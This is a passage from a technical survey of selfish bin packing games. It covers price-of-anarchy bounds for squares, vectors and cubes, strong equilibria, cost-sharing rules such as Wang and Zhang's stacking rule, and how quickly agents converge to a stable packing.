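The upper bound looks too pessimistic because it allows for the case where every optimal bin has a big square that covers just over 1/4 of it, and everything else ends up in equilibrium bins that are only 4/9 full. Squares of side just over 1/3 end up in such bins, but only three of them fit next to a big square, and they cover about 1/3 of the optimal bin. In the table, the squares that cover the rest of the optimal bin end up in equilibrium bins that are at least 9/16 full.

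### When groups can move

Single-size bins are not always stable if several squares can move together. For example, a bin with nine squares of side just over 1/4 has an L-shaped strip left with room for seven squares of side just over 1/5. All seven would gain by moving there together, because their current bins are about 64 per cent full and the shared bin would be about 84 per cent full.

Fernandes and colleagues found a list of squares, all with sides just over 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that withstands group moves. If a group moves into a bin, the sides of all the other squares in that bin are multiples of the side of the group's smallest member, so one can cut them all into squares of that member's size. The bin then holds no more of these squares than the smallest member's old bin did, so the smallest member does not gain.

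An optimal bin can hold 1 square of side just over 1/2, 5 of side just over 1/4, 13 of side just over 1/8 and, in general, 2^(i+1) − 3 of side just over 1/2^i. In the equilibrium, a bin holds (2^i − 1)² squares of that last size. The strong price of anarchy, which is the price of anarchy over strong equilibria, is therefore at least

1 + 5/9 + 13/49 + 29/225 + … ≈ 2.076.

The abstract of the paper gives the slightly lower figure of 2.0747.

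The upper bound is 2.3605, and its proof uses the fact that squares from several poorly filled bins could move to a new bin together. For instance, nine squares with sides between 1/4 and 1/3 always fit into one bin and fill at least 9/16 of it. If nine bins were each less than 9/16 full and each had such a square, these nine squares could move to an empty bin and all gain. So all but a fixed number of the bins with only small squares are at least 9/16 full.

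For the other bins, the proof distinguishes two cases, using a threshold x of about 0.629:

- Some big square of side at most x is alone in its bin. Medium squares of side at most 1 − x could join it in threes, and larger medium squares could gather in fours in a new bin. Almost all bins with medium squares but no big one must therefore have an area of at least 4(1 − x)², or about 0.55.
- No big square of side at most x is alone in its bin. Almost all bins with a big square then have an area of at least x², or about 0.40, instead of 1/4.

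With the chosen threshold, both cases give the same bound. Since 2.3605 is below 2.3634, group moves strictly improve the worst case for squares, though these figures guarantee only a tiny improvement.

For rectangles, Fernandes and colleagues state without a full proof that group moves keep the ratio bounded, because all but a constant number of bins would be at least 1/4 full. Group moves break up their example of slabs and posts when k is at least 3, because all the slabs can move together to an empty bin and fill more than 3/4 of it, so each of them gains.

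But the claim fails if the sizes shrink faster. Let bin i hold a slab that is 1 wide and 1/4^i high, and a post that is 1/4^i wide and 1 − 1/4^i high. The items in each bin then have total areas of about 0.438, 0.121, 0.031 and so on, and no group can gain by moving.

To check this, consider any group, and let bin j be the fullest bin that one of its members leaves. No item from bin j or an emptier bin fits into a bin fuller than bin j, because the slab and post there use the full height and the slab is too thick for the group's posts. So the new bin can contain only items from bin j and emptier bins. There are three possibilities:

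- If the new bin has only slabs or only posts, its area is less than (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …)/4^j, which is (4/3)/4^j.
- If it has slabs and the post from bin j but no other post, the slabs are at most 1/4^j high in total, so the new bin is no fuller than bin j was.
- If it has slabs and any other post, the slabs have to be thinner still, and the area is less than (3/2)/4^j.

The area of bin j is at least (7/4)/4^j. The member that leaves bin j therefore never gains, and the packing is a strong equilibrium. All the items still fit in two bins, so the strong price of anarchy for rectangles is also unbounded. The same example works under NFDH.

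### Several resources and higher dimensions

The filling argument also applies to other kinds of items, but its bound can grow quickly with the number of resources or dimensions. The table compares this bound with the best known results, using log for the natural logarithm.

| Items | Filling argument alone | Price of anarchy | Strong price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 2 | about 1.64 | about 1.61 |
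| Squares | 4 | 2.3634 to 2.6875 | 2.076 to 2.3605 |
| Vectors with d ≥ 2 components | 2d | about d + 0.657 | order log d |
| d-dimensional cubes, d large | 2^d | d/(5 log d) to 2^d | at least log d |

Vectors describe items that need several resources at once, such as processor time and memory. A set of items fits in a bin if its total demand for each of the d resources is at most 1, so checking whether one more item fits takes only d additions. *Selfish Vector Packing* (Epstein and Kleiman, 2021) divides a bin's cost among its items in proportion to the sum of each item's components.

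If two bins each have a total load below 1/2, summed over all resources, their contents fit into one bin, and an item in the emptier bin would gain by moving to the other. An equilibrium therefore has at most one bin with a load below 1/2. An optimal bin can have a load of up to d, which gives the bound 2d. Epstein and Kleiman proved that the exact value is between d + 0.657067 and d + 0.657143.

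An example with two resources shows why the ratio grows with d. Suppose 9,900 items each need 1 per cent of a bin's processor time and 0.01 per cent of its memory, and another 9,900 items need the reverse. One equilibrium packs each kind separately, with 100 items to a bin, and uses 198 bins. No item can move, because each bin has one resource fully used and every item needs some of both. But 99 items of each kind fit in one bin, so 100 bins are enough. With d resources, the same construction gives a ratio close to d.

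Groups can break up this equilibrium, because 99 items of each kind could start a new bin together and pay about half as much. Epstein and Kleiman showed that the strong price of anarchy grows only in proportion to log d. But even the best strong equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor of order log d. Some ordinary equilibrium is always optimal, by the same argument as in one dimension, so requiring stability against groups can rule out every packing close to the optimum.

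For d-dimensional cubes, the theorem of Meir and Moser holds with ℓ^d + (1 − ℓ)^d in place of ℓ² + (1 − ℓ)². The proof for squares then works for cubes with α = 1/2^d, so Kohayakawa and colleagues concluded that the price of anarchy is at most 2^d.

They also showed that bins filled with cubes of one size are still equilibria, so any bin that mixes many sizes gives a lower bound. In three dimensions, Epstein and van Stee packed a bin with cubes that would fill 2.956 bins if separated by size, while the filling argument gives an upper bound of 8.

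In high dimensions, one bin can hold almost all the cubes from many single-size bins, as Kohayakawa, Miyazawa and Wakabayashi (2021) describe in *A tight lower bound for the online bounded space hypercube bin packing*. If there is one single-size bin for each side length just over 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, down to about a constant times (log d)/d, and the dimension d is large enough, then 90 per cent of the cubes from every one of these bins fit together into a single bin. Their total volume is small enough because a bin of cubes with sides just over 1/k is only about ((k − 1)/k)^d full, which is tiny when k is much smaller than d.

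The difficulty is keeping the cubes from overlapping, which only requires any two to be separated in at least one of the d directions. For each size, the proof picks about half of the directions at random, in which cubes of that size may stand against the far wall of the bin. In the other directions, they start from the near wall and leave a gap at the far wall. A smaller cube cannot overlap a larger one if it stands against the far wall in a direction where the larger one leaves a gap. When d is large, there are so many such directions that at least 10/11 of the cubes of each size avoid all the larger cubes.

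The resulting lower bound of d/(5 log d) holds only for sufficiently large d. The same method, using only sides just over 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, gives the lower bound of log d for strong equilibria. Kohayakawa and colleagues write that they do not see how to close the exponential gap between d/(5 log d) and 2^d.

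## Dividing the cost of a bin so that stable packings are good

The filling argument works for many cost-sharing formulas, but these formulas lead to different equilibria. For one-dimensional items, the choice of formula alone can lower the price of anarchy from about 1.64 to 4/3.

### What a rule should satisfy

Wang and Zhang list six properties that a designer might want from a cost-sharing rule:

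- Budget balance: the shares in every bin add up to 1.
- Locality: an item's share depends only on which items are in its bin.
- Monotonicity: an item never pays more because others have joined its bin.
- Fairness: of two items in the same bin, the larger pays at least as much as the smaller.
- Stability: every list of items has at least one pure Nash equilibrium.
- Polynomial-time computability: a fast algorithm can work out all the shares.

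Proportional sharing has all six properties. Fairness is a weak requirement, since it allows the largest item to pay nearly the whole cost of the bin. The first three properties together imply that no item gains by moving to an empty bin, because an item alone in a bin pays 1 and, by monotonicity, pays at most 1 in any other bin.

### Equal shares and other weights

The simplest rule charges each of the k items in a bin 1/k. Dósa and Epstein (2018) point out in *The Convergence Time for Selfish Bin Packing* that this rule needs no information from the agents, who might misreport their sizes. Its weakness is that small items prefer sharing a bin with other small items to filling the gap beside a large one.

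Suppose there are 42 items of each of four sizes, slightly above 1/2, 1/3, 1/7 and 1/43. These fractions add up to just under 1, so one item of each size fits into a bin and 42 bins are enough. But under equal shares it is also stable to pack each size separately, with one, two, six and 42 items to a bin. An item of size 1/3 pays 1/2 in its pair and would also pay 1/2 next to an item of size 1/2. An item of size 1/7 pays 1/6 and would pay at least 1/3 in any bin of larger items. This packing uses 42 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 71 bins, or 1.69 times the optimum. It is not stable under proportional sharing, where an item pays less in a fuller bin, because an item of size 1/3 could move from its pair, which fills 2/3 of a bin, to join an item of size 1/2 in a bin that would then be 5/6 full.

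Equal and proportional shares are both cases of a general formula. Give each item a positive weight w, and let it pay w/W in a bin of total weight W. Dósa and Epstein (2012), in *Generalized selfish bin packing*, proved that some optimal packing is stable for every choice of weights. An item of weight w gains by moving from a bin of weight W to one of weight V exactly when V + w > W. The move changes the sum of the squared bin weights by

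(V + w)² + (W − w)² − V² − W² = 2w(V + w − W),

which is positive. The sum therefore rises with every move, and the rest of the argument is the same as for proportional sharing.

The price of anarchy is at most 1.7 for every choice of weights, because First Fit can produce every stable packing. Order the bins of a stable packing from heaviest to lightest and give First Fit the items bin by bin. If an item from a later bin fit into an earlier one, it would gain by moving there, and the packing wouldn't be stable. So no such item fits, and First Fit rebuilds the same packing. The bound is tight if an adversary picks the weights along with the sizes. Equal shares are only slightly better, with a price of anarchy between 1.69664 and 1.699396, according to *Quality of equilibria for selfish bin packing with cost sharing variants* (2020).

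Letting groups move together barely helps under these rules. The strong equilibria are the packings that result from repeatedly filling a bin with the heaviest set of remaining items that fits. With equal weights, the heaviest set is the one with the most items, so the small items again go together and leave the large ones on their own. *Generalized selfish bin packing* gives a price of anarchy of about 1.691 for strong equilibria with equal weights. Even the best strong equilibrium can use 1.61 times the optimal number of bins, or 1.7 times with arbitrary weights.

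In *Selfish bin packing under Harmonic mean cost sharing mechanism*, Gai, Xu and colleagues (2021) charged larger items less than smaller ones in the same bin, the opposite of proportional sharing. This gives up fairness without a clear gain, since the price of anarchy is between 5/3 and about 1.722.

### Filling the space beside large items

Items larger than 1/2 account for much of the loss under proportional sharing. Without them, the price of anarchy is at most 22/15, or about 1.467, instead of 1.64. The loss depends on whether smaller items fill the space next to a large one, and the next group of rules gives them more incentive to do so.

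*Bin packing game with a price of anarchy of 3/2* (2018) made an item's payment depend on its own size and the size of the largest item in its bin, which lowered the price of anarchy to 1.5. Wang and Zhang also describe a rule by Zhang and Zhang that keeps proportional shares in bins without a large item and gives a discount to items that share a bin with a large item. The discount extends the upper bound of 22/15 on the price of anarchy from lists without large items to all lists. A mechanism by Chen, Nong and Fang has a price of anarchy between 1.47407 and 1.4748.

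In *Using weight decision for decreasing the price of anarchy*, Dósa, Kellerer and Tuza (2019) kept the formula w/W but let the designer choose the weights as a function of the sizes. Their best choice has a price of anarchy of at most 16/11, or about 1.4545, and Wang and Zhang give a lower bound of 1.4528 for it. If an adversary sets the weights instead, the same formula guarantees only 1.7.

### Stacking the items by size

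Under proportional sharing, an item compares the total loads of bins. Wang and Zhang designed a rule under which most items compare only the total size of the items larger than themselves. It works as follows:

1. Rank all items from largest to smallest, with a fixed order for items of equal size.
2. Stack the items in each bin in this order, with the largest at the bottom. An item's height is the total size of the items beneath it.
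3. Fix a threshold Λ between 0 and 1 and a cost density f. The density decreases from height 0 to height Λ, has a total area of 1 over that range, and is 0 above it.
4. Charge an item of size s at height h the area under f between h and h + s.
5. If the stack ends below Λ, charge the remaining area to the largest item.

One possible density is f(x) = 2/Λ − 2x/Λ² for x from 0 to Λ, and 0 for larger x. The area under it from 0 to x is 1 − (1 − x/Λ)² for x up to Λ, and 1 beyond that.

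If Λ = 3/4 and a bin holds items of sizes 0.5 and 0.3, the larger item pays 1 − (1 − 2/3)² = 8/9, or about 0.889. The stack ends at 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the smaller item pays the remaining 1/9, or about 0.111. The table compares the shares in three bins.

| Bin | Shares under the stacking rule | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.889, 0.111 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.889, 0.111, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
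| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.787, 0.213 | 0.571, 0.429 |

In the last bin, the stack ends at 0.7, and the cost share of the item of size 0.4 is the area between 0.7 and 0.75, which is 0.004.

The rule satisfies budget balance, locality, monotonicity and fairness for any Λ and f, and it is easy to compute with the linear density. Stability is the only property that is difficult to prove.

An item that is not the largest in its bin gains by moving exactly when it pays something now and could be at a greater height in another bin. The largest item in a bin gains by moving in two cases: when it can join a bin with a larger item, or when its own bin is less than Λ full and it can join smaller items in a bin that would then be fuller than its current one.

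These conditions do not depend on the density, so every f with the same Λ leads to the same equilibria. The designer can therefore make the charges less steep without losing efficiency. With an almost flat density, the items of sizes 0.5 and 0.3 pay about 0.667 and 0.333, which is close to proportional sharing.

The packing of the 168 items into 71 bins is not stable under this rule. The thirds in a pair are at heights 0 and 1/3, and each would be at height 1/2 if it moved on top of an item of size 1/2.

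### Choosing the threshold

Wang and Zhang show that raising Λ can remove equilibria but never adds any. A low threshold is harmful because an item at or above it pays nothing and has no reason to move, even when it blocks a useful space.

When Λ = 1/2, a list of 100 items of size 0.5 and 100 of size 0.01 has a stable packing with one of each in every bin, because the small items pay nothing and the large ones fit nowhere else. This packing uses 100 bins, while the optimum uses 51, with two large items in each of 50 bins and all the small items in the last. Longer lists of this kind, with smaller small items, bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 2.

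Wang and Zhang give a similar example for Λ = 2/3, with a ratio that approaches 3/2. In one version, 20 items have size 2/3, 20 have size 1/3 and 30 have size 1/30. The stable packing has 20 bins that each hold one item of size 2/3 and one small item, and 10 bins that each hold two items of size 1/3 and one small item. The small items in the first 20 bins pay nothing, but they leave too little room for an item of size 1/3. The stable packing therefore uses 30 bins, while the optimum is 21.

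At Λ = 3/4 the price of anarchy is 4/3. For higher thresholds, Wang and Zhang do not know whether an equilibrium always exists.

### Why some optimal packing is stable

Instead of following the agents' moves, the proof for the stacking rule with Λ = 3/4 picks out a particular optimal packing.

Consider all packings with the fewest possible bins. For each, list the largest item of every bin in order of decreasing size, and keep the packings whose list is highest in dictionary order. Then list the heights of all the other items, again taking larger items first, and choose a packing P whose second list is highest in dictionary order. In P, only an item that is the largest in its bin can gain by moving. If any other item could reach a greater height, its move would leave the heights of all larger items unchanged and so raise the second list.

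Suppose P is not stable. Then some item a, the largest in its bin A, gains by moving. Consider the largest item in each bin, let b be the smallest of these, and call b's bin the last bin. We next show that b is alone in the last bin.

Suppose instead that the last bin has other items, and let x be the largest of them. Then x does not fit into any other bin, since it would be higher on top of that bin's largest item. (Wang and Zhang add a condition on P to deal with ties.) Any bin with room for a has room for x, so a can only move to the last bin. Item a gains from this move only if A is less than 3/4 full. Since x does not fit into A, x is larger than 1/4, so A contains at most two items larger than x.

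Let y be the second-largest item in A. It exists, because otherwise a's move would save a bin, and it is smaller than b, because otherwise the move would give an optimal packing with a higher list of largest items. Swap everything in A except a and y with everything in the last bin except b. Both new bins are valid, because the one with a and y is no fuller than the last bin would be after a's move, and the one with b is no fuller than A was. The swap puts x on top of a instead of b without lowering any larger item, which contradicts the choice of P.

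So b is alone in the last bin. Since a gains by joining b, the items a would leave behind have a smaller total size than b. If a moves, those items form a new last bin.

This suggests a second packing, Q. Keep the same largest items in all bins but the last, make the load of the last bin as small as possible, and then make the other items' heights as great as possible, as before. No item in Q gains by moving:

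- An item in the last bin fits nowhere else, because moving it would reduce that bin's load further.
- The largest items of the other bins are bigger than anything in the last bin, so they don't fit into each other's bins either. One of them may fit into the last bin, but the items it left behind would be at least as large in total as that bin's load, or they would make a smaller last bin. The move would therefore not put it in a fuller bin.
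- Every other item is already at a height greater than the whole load of the last bin, and the choice of heights rules out moves among the other bins.

So either P or Q is a stable optimal packing, and the price of stability is 1. The result also holds for thresholds below 3/4, because lowering Λ preserves every equilibrium. The proof fails above 3/4, because A could then contain three items larger than x.

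### Why every stable packing is within 4/3

The proof takes any stable packing with m bins at Λ = 3/4 and orders the bins from fullest to emptiest. It first shows that if the smallest item in a bin has a positive cost share, that item does not fit into any earlier bin.

Let t be the smallest item in bin C, and suppose it pays something and fits into an earlier bin B. If the packing is stable, t does not gain by moving, so the items in B larger than t have a total size no greater than that of the items beneath t in C. But B is at least as full as C, so it must contain items smaller than t. The largest of these, u, sits no higher in B than t does in C. It fits into C, because t fits into B, C is no fuller than B, and u is smaller than t. In C, u would be on top of every item, including t, so it would gain by moving, which contradicts stability.

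The last two bins therefore hold more than 1 in total. Either the smallest item of the last bin does not fit into the second-to-last bin, or that item pays nothing and both bins are at least 3/4 full. If the third-to-last bin is also at least 3/4 full, the total size of all items is more than (3/4)(m − 2) + 1, so the optimum is greater than (3/4)(m − 1).

The remaining case is that the third-to-last bin is less than 3/4 full. Let L be the load of the second-to-last bin, which is between 1/2 and 3/4. Wang and Zhang divide the items into three types:

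- super items, of size at least L;
- regular items, larger than 1 − L but smaller than L;
- tiny items, of size at most 1 − L.

A super item cannot share a bin with a regular item or another super item. Regular items are larger than 1/4, so at most three fit in a bin.

The last two bins contain no tiny items. A tiny item in the last bin would fit into the second-to-last one, which the first step rules out. Suppose the second-to-last bin contains a tiny item. The tiny item is not alone there, since its size is below L. The smallest item t in this bin does not fit into the preceding bin, so t is larger than 1/4. The second-to-last bin is less than 3/4 full, so it contains just t and one other item c, which is smaller than 1/2. The tiny item must be t, since t is the smaller of the two.

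Since t is tiny, it fits into the last bin, where every item is larger. t does not gain by moving there, so c is at least as large as the load of the last bin. That load is then below 1/2, so c fits there too. Since c does not gain by moving either, t is at least as large as the load of the last bin. But that load is more than 1 − L, which contradicts the assumption that t is tiny.

A good position is therefore always available for a tiny item in the second-to-last bin, which has room for one more and contains only larger items. In each earlier bin, the super and regular items must have a total size of at least L, since otherwise its largest tiny item would gain height by moving to the second-to-last bin. So each of the first m − 1 bins contains one super item, two regular items or three regular items. Let k₁, k₂ and k₃ be the numbers of bins of these kinds.

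In an optimal packing, each super item needs a bin without regular items. The last bin contains at least one more item that is not tiny. We can assume this item is regular, since an extra super item would only raise the count, so there are at least 2k₂ + 3k₃ + 1 regular items.

Any two of the k₂ + 1 largest of them have a total size of at least L. Among the k₂ bins with two regular items, consider the one whose larger item is smallest. Its two items are no larger than the two smallest of the k₂ + 1, and together they have size at least L. A third regular item is larger than 1 − L, so it does not fit in a bin with two of the k₂ + 1 largest. So every bin with three regular items contains at most one of the k₂ + 1 largest and at least two of the other k₂ + 3k₃.

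An optimal packing therefore has at most (k₂ + 3k₃)/2 bins with three regular items. If N bins contain regular items, they hold at most 2N + (k₂ + 3k₃)/2 of them, which gives

N ≥ ½ · (2k₂ + 3k₃ + 1 − (k₂ + 3k₃)/2) = ¾ · (k₂ + k₃) + ½.

Including the k₁ bins for super items, OPT is more than (3/4)(m − 1), so a stable packing has fewer than (4/3) · OPT + 1 bins.

The three-bin packing of the six items with sizes 0.4 and 0.3 remains stable under the new rule if the lone 0.3 ranks last among the four items of that size. This packing uses 3/2 times the optimal number of bins, but the extra bin in the bound allows for this.

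### A list that no such rule can handle

Wang and Zhang credit Dósa, Kellerer and Tuza with an instance showing that the price of anarchy is at least 4/3 under any rule that never makes it worthwhile to move to an empty bin. One can build such an instance by finding a wasteful packing in which no item fits into any other bin in use. Each item can then move only to an empty bin, so the packing is stable under every such rule.

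This example has 99 pairs of items, where pair i has sizes 0.400 − 0.001i and 0.301 + 0.001i, and 99 more items of size 0.300. The first pair has sizes 0.399 and 0.302. The table shows two ways to pack all the items.

| Packing | Number of bins | Contents | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 99 | one pair | 0.701 |
| | 33 | three items of size 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Optimal | 98 | first item of pair i, second item of pair i − 1, and a 0.300 | 1.000 |
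| | 2 | the three items left over | 1.099 in total |

In the wasteful packing, each pair leaves a space of 0.299, which is too small for the smallest item, of size 0.300. The packing is stable and uses 132 bins, while the optimum is 100. If the list has 3k pairs and the sizes change in smaller steps, the wasteful packing uses 4k bins and the optimum is at most 3k + 1, so the ratio approaches 4/3 as k grows.

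Each pair leaves slightly too little room for the smallest items. The optimal bins are exactly full because each combines items from neighbouring pairs, which together are 0.001 smaller than an original pair. The space saved adds up along the list and appears in the two bins for leftovers.

*A bin packing game with cardinality constraints under the best cost rule* shows that if each bin can hold at most k items, the price of anarchy is at least 2 − 2/k under any rule where being alone never lowers an item's cost. For k = 3 this lower bound is again 4/3, and the list above proves it, since no bin there has more than three items. For k = 10 the bound rises to 1.8. An optimal bin might have two items of about half its capacity and eight tiny ones. In a bad stable packing, the tiny items are packed ten to a bin, and the larger items are paired so that each pair leaves slightly too little room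 for a tiny item.

### What it would take to go below 4/3

Agents could escape the wasteful packing only if some item preferred to open a new bin. Under budget balance, an item alone in a bin pays 1, so that item would have to be paying more than 1 now. The other items in its bin would then pay less than 0 in total, so at least one of them would have a negative share. Monotonicity rules this out, so 4/3 is the best possible price of anarchy for any rule with all six properties.

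Allowing negative payments can leave a list with no stable packing. Suppose two items fit together, and a local, budget-balanced rule charges the first 1.1 and the second −0.1. If the list contains only these two items, neither possible packing is stable. When they are together, the first leaves to pay 1 alone, and when they are apart, the second joins the first to be paid 0.1. A rule that is local, budget-balanced and stable can therefore charge an item more than 1 only in bins with at least three items.

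The designer could also give up budget balance by charging a lone item less than 1 and paying the difference. An item could then gain by opening a new bin, but the lower charge alone does not ensure that any item will. Wang and Zhang conclude that improving on 4/3 would require redefining the game, with negative payments or some other kind of selfish behaviour.

### Machines that idle first

Wang and Zhang also found a scheduling rule that creates almost the same incentives. In their game, identical machines are available only during a fixed window of length T. Each job is an agent that picks a machine and tries to finish early, and the social cost is the number of machines in use. If a planner assigns the jobs, this is ordinary bin packing, with jobs as items and machines as bins.

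The usual scheduling rules do badly here because if machines start work as soon as the window opens, each job prefers a machine to itself, and the only equilibrium uses one machine per job. Wang and Zhang instead have each machine wait until the remaining time is just enough for its jobs, then run them from shortest to longest.

For example, in a 10-hour window, a machine with a 3-hour job and a 5-hour job idles for 2 hours, then runs the 3-hour job until hour 5 and the 5-hour job until hour 10. If a 2-hour job joins, it runs during the idle time and finishes at hour 2, without affecting the others. On its own machine, it would finish at hour 10.

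In general, a job's finishing time is the end of the window minus the total length of the longer jobs on its machine. A job therefore finishes earlier when the longer jobs on its machine have a greater total length, just as an item under the stacking rule does better when it is higher. A job alone on a machine finishes at the end of the window, so no job gains by moving to an empty machine, and the lower bound of 4/3 applies.

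The two games differ in how they treat the largest item. Under the stacking rule, the largest item pays an extra charge for the remaining area when its bin is less than Λ full, so it prefers fuller bins. In the scheduling game, the longest job on a machine always finishes at the end of the window, however much other work the machine has. To match this, the packing game must drop the extra charge and set Λ = 1. The linear density becomes f(x) = 2 − 2x, and the shares in a bin with load H add up to 1 − (1 − H)² instead of 1. In the bin with items of sizes 0.5 and 0.3, the shares are 0.75 and 0.21, and the planner must pay the missing 0.04.

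In an equilibrium, every bin except the last is more than half full, so the planner's subsidy covers less than a quarter of the cost of each of those bins. A density with nearly all its area below 1/2 would make the subsidy for those bins as small as desired without changing the equilibria, but the largest items would then pay almost the entire cost.

Without the extra charge, the proof that some optimal packing is stable is short. Among all packings with the fewest bins, it takes the one whose list of heights, ordered from the largest item to the smallest, is largest in dictionary order. Any profitable move would produce a larger list, so no profitable move exists. The price of anarchy is again 4/3, by a similar count of super, regular and tiny items.

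One idea here solves both the problem of designing scheduling policies and that of designing cost shares, which Wang and Zhang note researchers had regarded as fundamentally different. In the version without budget balance, BFD's packing is always a strong equilibrium, and the worst equilibrium stays within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum. With budget balance, Wang and Zhang could prove that BFD's packing is always a strong equilibrium only by lowering the threshold to 2/3, which raises the price of anarchy to at least 3/2.

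## Finding and reaching a stable packing in polynomial time

A planner who runs BFD can propose the packing to the agents, who will keep it if it is stable. Without a planner, the agents have to reach a stable packing through their own moves. Under proportional sharing, a planner can compute a stable packing in polynomial time, but the agents can take exponentially long to reach one themselves.

### How many moves the agents need

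Bilò bounded the number of moves using the sum of the squared loads, which rises with every profitable move. Let M be a common denominator of the item sizes, and let a be the smallest size. All loads are multiples of 1/M, so a profitable move puts an item in a bin at least 1/M fuller than its old bin was before the move. The sum of squares therefore rises by at least 2a/M per move. The sum never exceeds n, the number of items, so the agents make at most nM/(2a) moves. For the six items of sizes 0.4 and 0.3, M is 10 and the bound is 100 moves.

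This bound is not polynomial in the length of the input, because sizes with 20 decimal places can make M as large as 10²⁰. In their 2026 paper, Miyazawa and Vignatti showed that the agents can need exponentially many moves. They borrowed an example from load balancing, a game in which every item prefers an emptier bin. There, an item of size w moves from a bin with load H to one with load H′ if H′ + w is less than H. Moving back would take it from a bin with load H′ + w to one whose load becomes H, which is fuller. Every load-balancing move is therefore a profitable packing move in reverse, as long as the bins have enough capacity.

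Even-Dar and co-authors had already constructed load-balancing games with n items and m bins that take at least (n/(m − 1)²)^(m−1) moves. Reversing this sequence of moves gives a series of profitable moves in the packing game, and none of the packings along the way is stable. With 1,000 items and 11 bins, the sequence has at least 10 billion moves.

In the reversed sequence, an item does not always move to the best bin available. If the bins have no capacity limit and every item that moves picks the fullest other bin, the agents need at most kn moves, where k is the number of distinct sizes. While the same bin stays fullest, each item joins it at most once. Another bin can overtake it only when an item leaves it for the second-fullest bin. The new fullest bin is then ahead by at least that item's size, so only a larger item can cause the next change.

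Even then, some lists take about n²/4 moves. Suppose two bins each hold one item of each of the sizes 3, 9, 27 and so on. If the items move in the worst order, each time a larger item switches bins, all the smaller ones follow it. With ten sizes, the 20 items make 100 moves before they are all in the same bin.

For bins with limited capacity, Miyazawa and Vignatti, in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Selfish Bin Packing*, proved that best moves reach an equilibrium in O(mw² + nw) steps and also in O(nkw) steps, where sizes are whole numbers and w is the largest. The mw² term comes from squaring the part of each bin's load that exceeds the capacity minus w and adding up the squares. This sum is at most mw², and it rises by at least 1 with every move into or out of a bin above that level. For 1,000 items with sizes from 1 to 10, nkw is 100,000, whereas the square of the total size,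 which also limits the number of moves, can approach 100 million. But w can be exponential in its number of digits, so it remains open whether best moves can also take exponentially long.

The agents converge faster if they ignore small gains. Suppose an agent moves only when this cuts its payment by more than a fraction δ. Bilò showed that n agents with items of size at least a then make at most n/(2δa²) moves, whatever the denominator M. For 100 items of size at least 0.1 and δ = 10 per cent, the limit is 50,000 moves. Profitable moves never open a new bin, so a planner can start from a nearly optimal packing and let the agents make these moves. If no item is smaller than some fixed size, this takes polynomial time and ends in a nearly optimal packing where no agent can move to cut its payment by more than a fraction δ.

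Changing the cost rule can also speed up convergence. Under equal shares, the number of items in a bin replaces its load. The sum of the squares of these numbers is at most n² and rises by at least 2 with each move, so the agents make at most n²/2 moves, however many digits the sizes have. Dósa and Epstein have since proved a better bound. Miyazawa and Vignatti also cite their own logarithmic and polynomial bounds for a distributed version of the proportional game.

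### Stable packings that a planner can compute

A planner can compute a stable packing without following the agents' moves. Miyazawa and Vignatti credit Yu and Zhang with a centralized algorithm that does this in polynomial time under proportional sharing. Finding the best stable packing is NP-hard, as Bilò pointed out, because it is also optimal among all packings.

Computing a strong equilibrium is NP-hard too. Under proportional sharing, the strong equilibria are the outputs of the Subset Sum algorithm, which fills each bin in turn as full as the remaining items allow.

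The algorithm's output is a strong equilibrium because in any group that moves, at least one member does not gain. This is a member that leaves B, the earliest-filled bin that anyone in the group leaves. It cannot join a bin filled before B, because nobody has left that bin and the algorithm would have packed the larger set there. Its new bin therefore contains only items that were still unpacked when the algorithm filled B. The algorithm could have chosen that set for B, so the new bin is no fuller than B was, and the member does not gain.

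Conversely, take any strong equilibrium and suppose its fullest bin is not as full as possible. Then some set of items with a greater total size fits into one bin. All of them would gain by moving to an empty bin together, which contradicts the definition of a strong equilibrium. So the algorithm could have packed the fullest bin first. The same argument then applies to the remaining items.

Suppose the item sizes total 2. If some of the items add up to exactly 1, every strong equilibrium fills exactly two bins. A polynomial-time method for computing strong equilibria would therefore solve PARTITION. As with convergence, the difficulty comes from sizes with many digits. If the n sizes are whole numbers and the capacity is C, going through the items and recording which totals up to C they can reach finds the fullest set in about nC steps.

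The next example shows how wasteful the Subset Sum algorithm can be. There are 210 items of each of four sizes, and a bin can hold one item of each size together, so the optimum is 210 bins. The algorithm first fills bins with the smallest items, because ten of them fill a bin exactly and no other combination does.

| Size | Items per bin | Load | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 10 | 1.000 | 21 |
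| 0.126 | 7 | 0.882 | 30 |
| 0.251 | 3 | 0.753 | 70 |
| 0.501 | 1 | 0.501 | 210 |

The algorithm never has a tie between different combinations of sizes here, so every strong equilibrium uses 331 bins, or 1.576 times the optimum. The optimal packing is stable against moves by single items, but ten of the smallest items would leave it as a group.

Graham found lists of this kind that approach the ratio of 1.6067 and conjectured that none is worse. Epstein and colleagues proved this more than 35 years later. They add up what the items of one optimal bin pay in a strong equilibrium. When the algorithm packs an item x from this bin, let T be the total size of the bin's items that are still unpacked, including x, and let y be the size of the smallest of them. These items fit together, so the bin that receives x has a load of at least T. Apart from exceptions that add at most one bin overall, its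 load is also more than 1 − y, since otherwise the smallest item would still fit. So x pays at most its size divided by the larger of T and 1 − y. The total is greatest when the sizes are close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the items then pay 1, 1/3, 1/7 and so on.

The ratio drops to about 1.377 if no item is larger than half a bin.

### BFD and the choice of threshold

BFD's packings are not always stable under proportional sharing, but Wang and Zhang's stacking rule can make them stable. Under this rule, an item's payment depends on its height, and the largest item in a bin less than Λ full pays an extra charge.

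BFD packs items from largest to smallest, so when it reaches an item, the bins contain only items that rank above it. It places the item in the fullest bin with room, which gives the item the greatest height available. After that, only the largest item in a bin can have a reason to move, which is to avoid the extra charge.

At Λ = 2/3, even these items stay. Suppose the largest item a of some bin A wants to move because A is less than 2/3 full. BFD opened A because a did not fit into any earlier bin, so a can only move to a later one. Let b be the largest item there. Since a fits into that bin, a and b fit together. BFD did not put b into A, so A must already have held at least two items when b was placed. These items were all at least as large as b, and adding b would have brought the load above 1, so the load of A was already more than 2/3, which contradicts the assumption.

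Wang and Zhang proved that no group can gain either, so BFD's packing is a strong equilibrium. It takes O(n log n) time to compute and keeps BFD's ratio of 11/9. They describe this as the best ratio known for a stable packing computed in polynomial time.

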